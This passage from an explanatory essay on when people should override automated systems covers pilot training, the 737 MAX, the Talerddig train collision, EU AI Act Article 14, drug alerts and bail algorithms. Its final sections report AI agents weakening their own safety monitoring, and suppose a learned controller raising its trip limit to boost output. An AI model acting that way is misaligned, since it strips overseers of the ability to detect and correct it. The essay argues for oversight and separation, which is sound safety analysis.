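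Evidence that upset training works is fairly thin. In a 2002 study for NASA, Gawron compared 40 newly hired airline pilots in five groups that differed in upset training and aerobatic experience. The pilots faced several kinds of upset in an aircraft that imitated an airliner. All 40 recovered from a sudden change of wind, which airline pilots practise regularly. Recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate, and very few pilots thought of using uneven engine thrust to stop a roll. These results support practising specific actions, but also suggest that practice with one kind of upset does not prepare pilots well for another.

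It will take many years of accident records to show whether better training prevents accidents. Suppose that loss of control destroys two airliners a year and that better training halves the number. It would take about 12 years of records before the change and 12 years after it to distinguish the improvement from luck. The aircraft would also change in that time, which would make it harder to attribute the improvement to training.

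### Hand flying and the 737 MAX

Regulators have also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In January 2013 the FAA asked US airlines to promote hand flying in suitable conditions, and in 2022 it issued broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. The results on recent practice support these policies only indirectly, because no study has randomly assigned airlines to adopt them. Hand flying adds to the other pilot's workload, so it is better practised in good weather and light traffic than on a difficult approach. Crews normally leave the autopilot on at cruising height, so pilots need a simulator to practise handling the aircraft there.

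Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in response to false sensor data, pilots who already flew the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX with a short computer course that did not mention MCAS. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, after trials in which many airline pilots had not used the correct emergency procedures. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again that November, it required every MAX pilot to complete a simulator session first. In the session, pilots practise dealing with a runaway stabiliser, moving the stabiliser with the hand wheel, and handling the contradictory alerts caused by a false angle-of-attack reading.

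The session corrects a weakness in Boeing's original tests, which left out those alerts. Regulators from several countries also tried the proposed training on airline crews before approving it. But no one can tell from the later safety record how much the training helps, because Boeing changed MCAS at the same time, and crews may no longer face the repeated nose-down commands they trained to handle.

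### The collision at Talerddig

Train drivers meet the same difficulty with much simpler equipment. On the evening of 21 October 2024, a two-car Transport for Wales train was due to wait in a passing loop at Talerddig, on a largely single-track line in mid Wales, to let another train pass. Its wheels slid on slippery rails. It ran through the loop onto the single line beyond and hit the oncoming train about 1,080 m past the point where it should have stopped. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries. Lancefield's *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* calls it Britain's first fatal crash involving more than one train in over 25 years.

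Trains drop sand in front of their wheels to improve grip, and this one had two systems for doing so. The automatic sander should have started when the wheels slid under braking, but it delivered no sand. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), the final report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concluded that an electrical fault in a relay or a switch had probably disabled it. Staff had pressed the sander's test button the day before and seen sand come out, but the button's current bypassed both the relay and the switch. As at the Salem reactor, a manual control that worked by a separate route had hidden a fault in the automatic one.

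The emergency sander was in working order, and the driver could still have used it by striking a yellow plunger in the cab. Once the emergency brakes are on, the plunger releases compressed gas that blasts sand under the leading wheels for about 37 seconds. RAIB simulated what would have happened if the driver had used the sander at different moments.

| When the driver strikes the plunger | Result |
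|---|---|
| When the emergency brakes come on, about 500 m before the stopping place | The train stops just past the stopping place, inside the loop |
| As the train passes the stopping place | It stops just beyond the points at the end of the loop |
| 18 seconds later, as it leaves the loop | It stops just beyond the marker where the signaller had told the other train to wait |
| 75 seconds after passing the stopping place | It probably still hits the other train, but at about 14 km/h instead of 39 |

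These estimates are cautious, because the simulated sander delivered less sand than the real one did in tests. The train was travelling at about 80 km/h when the emergency brakes came on and 54 km/h at the stopping place. The driver therefore had roughly 27 seconds in which striking the plunger would have kept the train inside the loop or very close to it.

The driver told investigators that it had not occurred to them. They had braked on slippery rails before, and the grip had always improved. The train was also slowing down, although at less than half the normal rate. If that had continued, it would have stopped 110 to 145 m after leaving the loop. Instead, it reached an exceptionally slippery downhill stretch, where the brakes did not slow it at all. By then the driver had called the signaller, which they later said had taken up their attention.

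RAIB classed the driver's training as only a "possible" underlying factor. The driver's assessments were up to date, and the company's questions about this type of train covered when and how to use the emergency sander. The driver also knew about the device from an earlier job as a maintenance technician, but had never used it while driving and did not remember any training on it. This fits Bainbridge's point that people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use, a problem that stress makes worse.

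RAIB surveyed other drivers at the company and found that they were also unclear about when to use the plunger. Under the company's written instructions, a driver had to judge that the train could not stop in the usual distance and that sand might help avoid a collision or another listed danger. The driver at Talerddig expected the train to stop, so these conditions did not seem to apply until very late.

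Frequent automatic braking may also have made the situation seem less urgent. The signalling system applies the normal brakes if a train approaches a speed restriction too fast. It had done so 17 times in the previous 21 days on the other train in the collision, and some drivers reported that it happened to them about once a week. The company did not know how common this was because it lacked the software to read the relevant recorder. It also did not know that warnings for one speed restriction could hide the first warnings for the next, as probably happened on the approach to Talerddig, so it could not train drivers to expect this.

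Network Rail, which owns the track, supplied a cab simulator when it introduced the signalling system, but the simulator fell out of use and was later scrapped. Since the accident, the train operator has briefed its drivers on the emergency sander and changed the test button so that it checks the whole circuit. RAIB also recommended a review of how the operator trains drivers for emergencies.

### A drill for the plunger

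The driver at Talerddig already knew about the plunger, so briefing drivers about it is not enough. Training also has to teach them to use it in response to a cue they will recognise under stress. The best cue would be something they can observe without predicting where the train will stop. Since the plunger works only in emergency braking, the rule could be to strike it whenever the emergency brakes are on, the wheels are sliding and the train has to stop before a particular place.

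Drivers who use the sander before they are sure they need it will sometimes use it unnecessarily. It works only once before staff have to refill it, and sand can interfere with points and with the circuits that detect trains. These drawbacks are small compared with a head-on collision, so the driver should not wait to be sure. The same reasoning applies to a crew that loses its airspeed readings. The autopilot disconnecting is a clear signal to hold a normal nose angle and engine power, and the crew can work out which probes have failed afterwards.

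Drivers also need to practise striking the plunger. A cheap model of the cab with a working plunger would be enough to make the movement familiar, whereas stall practice needs an accurate simulator because the pilot has to feel how the aircraft responds. The session should include warning the signaller, which the driver has to do after striking the plunger. At Talerddig the driver made a routine call. An emergency call could have stopped the oncoming train, which would have made the collision less violent but would not have prevented it.

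Finally, the slide should come as a surprise. An instructor could introduce it during an exercise about something else, such as a door fault, and change the place and the weather each time. In some runs the grip should return by itself, as the driver at Talerddig expected. The instructor should still give credit for striking the plunger in those runs, because the trainee could not have known that the grip would return.

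Transport for Wales could test the drill by copying Landman's experiment. It could give half the drivers in a group only the briefing and the other half both the briefing and the drill. Six months later, it could put them all through an unannounced slide and count how many in each half strike the plunger within 27 seconds.

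## Overriding the decisions of AI systems

An electrical fault probably stopped the automatic sander at Talerddig, and an engineer could use a circuit diagram to work out where to look for it. Many AI systems have no equivalent diagram because they are learned models, which get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by engineers. People who supervise a learned model can still switch it off, but they have less information to help them decide whether to.

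### Why a learned model is harder to supervise

Suppose the factory replaces the pressure vessel's controller with a learned model. A training program feeds the model the records of 10,000 past batches and adjusts its internal numbers until its heater settings hold the pressure near 10 bar. Anyone who knew the old controller's rule could predict what would happen if the sensor stuck at 9 bar. How well the learned model handles a stuck sensor may depend on whether the records included any, and the operator cannot find out by reading its internal numbers. The model may also work well with twenty liquids and overheat the twenty-first without warning.

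*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the change from programmed machines, whose logic people could read and correct, to models that derive their decisions from data, often in ways people cannot follow and faster than they can react. The case for letting operators override ordinary automation is stronger for these models, because their designers can foresee fewer of the failures. But it is also harder for operators to know when to override them, because they often cannot tell which situations the model handles badly.

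The rule against overriding safety systems depends on evidence that the system seldom acts falsely and cannot do much harm when it does. A technician can test the vessel's trip by feeding it a reading of 13 bar, because the trip responds to a single number. A model that reads fifty sensors at once can receive more combinations of readings than anyone could test. Unless engineers have other evidence of its reliability, operators have no good reason to defer to it as they defer to the trip. A learned model is therefore best used as a control system, with a conventional safety system behind it.

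### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can override them. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that builds such a system, called the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things.

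| What the overseer must be able to do | For a learned controller on the pressure vessel |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | The manual lists the liquids in the training records, and a second gauge exposes a drifting sensor |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training includes batches in which the model is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | The display shows the heater setting beside the pressure the model expects |
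| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The operator switches the heater to manual |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A button shuts down the model and the heater together |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The article's duty on over-reliance, which it also calls automation bias, is fairly weak because the provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, and nobody has to measure whether they notice the system's mistakes. On a narrow reading, a warning on the screen might satisfy the duty.

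The requirement for a safe state is harder to meet. Stopping the vessel's controller is safe if the heater stops too, but stopping a car's driving software at 70 mph is safe only if somebody is ready to steer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

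Article 14 does not distinguish control systems from safety systems. If the factory used a learned model as the vessel's trip, a literal reading of the article would let the operator reverse the trip and restore the heat, an action that the IAEA requires reactor designers to prevent. The article's qualifying words allow a better design, in which the operator can always stop the model but stopping it leaves the heat off.

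*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for automation, convenience or better performance, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller on a vessel with no trip would clearly endanger people if it failed. If the vessel has a reliable trip, the provider could argue that the controller's failure would not endanger anyone, so separating the two systems may affect the controller's legal status as well as its safety.

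The article does not apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. The Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft to their own safety laws, which will eventually include corresponding requirements, and the 2026 regulation moved factory machinery into the same group.

### When the article starts to apply

Under the amended Act, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a provider could keep selling an unchanged system for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

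Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no official standard for what makes human oversight effective.

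### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have years of records of people overruling software. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and may display a warning. These systems mostly follow written rules rather than learned ones, but the doctor faces the same choice as the operator of an AI system, to accept the output or overrule it.

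*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Where researchers checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, they judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but for drug interaction alerts the share that were appropriate ranged from none to the great majority.

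In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 92 per cent of the drug-interaction alerts, and a pharmacist judged 82 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Researchers found actual or potential harm from the drugs after 2.0 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 11.4 of every 100 inappropriate ones. So for every 100 overrides, about 2 cases of actual or potential harm followed the 18 inappropriate ones and about 1.6 followed the 82 appropriate ones.

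If obeying an alert would have cut the higher event rate to the lower one, obeying all 100 alerts would have prevented about 1.7 events. It would also have changed 82 prescriptions that needed no change, or nearly 50 for each event prevented. The comparison is rough, because patients whose doctors overrode wrongly may have been sicker to begin with, but it suggests that hospitals should let doctors override these alerts and that the alerts need to be more accurate.

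Many people who override a warning agree with it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92 per cent. The most common reason, given for a third of the overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. Plans to adjust the dose made up 27 per cent of the reasons. These doctors accepted the warning and proposed another safeguard, much like plant operators who bypass an automatic shutdown and post someone at a gauge. But as Poly and colleagues point out, nothing confirmed that doctors who promised to monitor had done so.

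Fewer unnecessary alerts may make doctors take the rest more seriously. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors accepted 40 per cent of interaction alerts in American primary-care practices that had screened out unimportant warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and still judged 68 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

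A hospital can also make an alert very hard to override. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. It warned against combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who saw the alert dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. The trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard limit can block necessary treatment when its rule does not cover every patient.

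### Experiments on overruling an algorithm

Drug alerts interrupt a decision the doctor has already made. In other settings, the software makes a prediction and a person decides whether to follow it, so researchers can compare the person alone, the software alone and the two together.

Green and Chen (2019) gave volunteers the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computed risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the score alone, so they would have done better on average by never overruling it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the experiment found no gain in accuracy, so the benefit was modest at best. Both report that the score worsened racial disparities in some circumstances.

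The volunteers were not judges, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, the judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. According to *Man and machine*, judges in such a trial followed 70 per cent of the recommendations. In Dane County, the recommendations did not make the bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk assessment or a large language model would have made them worse.

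The two experiments therefore had opposite results on whether the human or the software is better alone, but in both, people who could overrule the software gained little from having it. The Wisconsin result comes from one county, and researchers had to estimate part of the comparison because they cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence although both came from the same image. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case to either the radiologist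 or the AI. Banik and Hovakimyan's formula for handing over control likewise puts one party in charge at a time.

### When an override adds information

It is difficult to improve on a good model's decisions by overruling it. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a supervisor corrects 6 of its 10 mistakes but also wrongly overrules 9 of its 90 correct outputs. The final decisions contain 4 + 9 = 13 mistakes, three more than the model would have made alone.

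In general, let a be the share of outputs that are correct, c the share of the model's mistakes that the supervisor catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrules. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding helps only when

c × (1 − a) > w × a.

| Model's correct outputs | Most correct outputs a supervisor can overrule without doing net harm, if they catch 60% of mistakes |
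|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

As models improve, supervisors have to become far more selective about overruling them. If a model is 99 per cent accurate, a supervisor who wrongly overrules one in a hundred of its correct outputs does more harm than good, even while catching most of its mistakes. Supervisors can justify intervening more often if missing a mistake does much more harm than overruling a correct output, as when a driver brakes for what may be a stopped car.

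*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared judges who received similar bail cases because the court assigned cases more or less at random. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The better judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

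Access to other facts also helped child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to screen calls about possible abuse. A software fault gave some families the wrong score. A study by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. Like the vessel operator's second gauge, these sources helped because they did not depend on the part that had failed.

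Without such information, people often override at the wrong moments. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgement with an algorithm's, so they relied on it too much when they knew better and too little when they did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

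People can also override an AI system because they have a different aim. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A judge who gives a young offender a lighter sentence despite a high risk score may know that the score is accurate but think that youth matters more. Predictive accuracy cannot settle whether the judge is right. Departures that correlate with race are much harder to defend, so courts that let judges depart from the advice should monitor those departures.

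*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out principles for effective oversight. Overseers should know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding should not damage their careers, as it can if managers judge them by how many cases they clear. Article 14 covers the information overseers need fairly well but does not cover workload or targets.

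### AI in reactor control

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) write in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that advanced AI does not yet control or share control of hazardous processes in nuclear plants. They expect two forms of AI control. In shared control, the operator and the AI divide the work, and the operator may override the AI. In supervisory control, the AI runs the process, and the operator steps in during an emergency or when the AI requests it.

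The paper assumes that the AI is suitable in principle and examines what can go wrong in the takeover. The AI may ask for help too late, the operator may take control without understanding the state of the plant, or either may leave the transfer incomplete. A similar failure occurred with ordinary automation at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when nobody properly completed a switch from automatic to manual control of the rods and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

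Mascherona and colleagues keep the human as the fallback, but 40 seconds is far less than the 30 minutes that reactor designers normally allow operators. For fast faults, the fallback has to be another machine, preferably a simple one.

Researchers have mostly tested learned models as control systems. Tunkle and colleagues (2025), for example, trained models to turn the control drums of a simulated microreactor so that its power followed demand. The models tracked short changes better than a conventional controller. Over 300 minutes they were less accurate than the controller, but stayed within 1 per cent of the target. A separate protection system could still shut down such a reactor whatever the model did with the drums.

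Sha (2001) proposed a general version of this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller runs the machine while it stays within a region from which a simple, thoroughly checked controller could recover it. Simple logic monitors the boundary of that region and switches to the simple controller when the machine gets too close. In a reactor, the existing scram system, with its own sensors and breakers, can serve as the simple controller.

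Keeping the trip separate from the controller matters because nobody can accurately predict how often a learned model will fail. Suppose the vessel's learned controller drives the pressure past 13 bar once in ten years, and the trip fails 1 time in 1,000. The vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, rather than once in ten years without the trip. If the engineers had badly misjudged the controller and it failed once a month, the vessel would still burst only about once in 80 years, and the trip would activate so often that they would notice the problem within weeks.

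Sharing parts removes most of this benefit. If the trip used the controller's sensor, and that sensor caused one in twenty of the dangerous rises in pressure, the vessel would burst about once in 200 years instead of once in 10,000. The learned controller must also be unable to change the trip's limit or to reset or bypass the trip. Otherwise, a model rewarded for output during training might learn to set the limit to 15 bar because the plant then produces more.

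Separation does not remove the need for operators. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) argue in *Adaptive Automation* that plants need people to handle events that designers did not foresee and to act as the last line of defence when automation fails. They examine automation that changes its own level as conditions change, for instance by taking over tasks when the operator is overloaded. They found that it generally improved performance and may help operators recognise failures, though the research was limited. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) concluded in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that the NRC's guidance was not detailed enough for reviewing what should trigger such changes. These triggers would be harder to review if a learned model decided when to hand over control.

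### When the operator is an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing and taking actions by itself. It can act as the operator, running other software or equipment while a person supervises from further away. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Software that monitors an AI agent and raises an alarm or stops it is a safety system, so the agent should not interfere with it. An instruction to finish a job quickly, or to fix whatever is in the way, does not authorise a bypass, just as an order to finish a batch does not authorise the vessel's operator to turn the bypass key. Bypassing the monitoring requires the same safeguards as a bypass in a chemical plant, including a substitute, which could be a person who watches the agent until the monitoring is restored.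 If the monitoring blocks the task, the agent should stop the task and report the problem.

The agent should be free to start safety actions, such as pausing its own work or calling a person, because these usually have little downside. It should also report truthfully whether the monitoring is running. Otherwise, the next supervisor can't tell when it is off, like a vessel operator whose panel has no lamp to show that the trip is off.

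An agent's judgement that an alarm is false deserves even less weight than a reactor operator's. The operators at Three Mile Island misjudged the state of a machine, but an agent would be judging an alarm about its own conduct, and a misunderstanding that led it to do the wrong thing would also make the alarm look mistaken. Asking a second copy of the same model to check adds little because the copy is likely to share the misunderstanding, just as a second gauge on the pressurizer would have given the same misleading reading.

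Nobody should rely on the agent's obedience alone. As in a reactor, the design should rule out interference, so the monitoring should run on separate computers that the agent's account cannot change. Agents whose job is to maintain monitoring software can work on a copy, as long as a person tests the result and puts it into service.

The people in charge may also override the agent, which is a control system from their point of view. Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", so a company cannot comply by appointing another AI as the overseer. But the right to direct the agent does not let them order it to switch off its monitoring, just as a shift supervisor may not order an operator to defeat the vessel's trip. The agent should refuse such a request and refer it to whoever can approve a bypass.

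The agent's wording also matters when it refers a request to a person. At Urda, the driver who only questioned the order had it confirmed, while the one who contradicted it had it corrected. Asking "Shall I continue?" invites a quick yes. The agent should instead state that the step would turn off the monitoring and that it will not proceed without a named person's approval.
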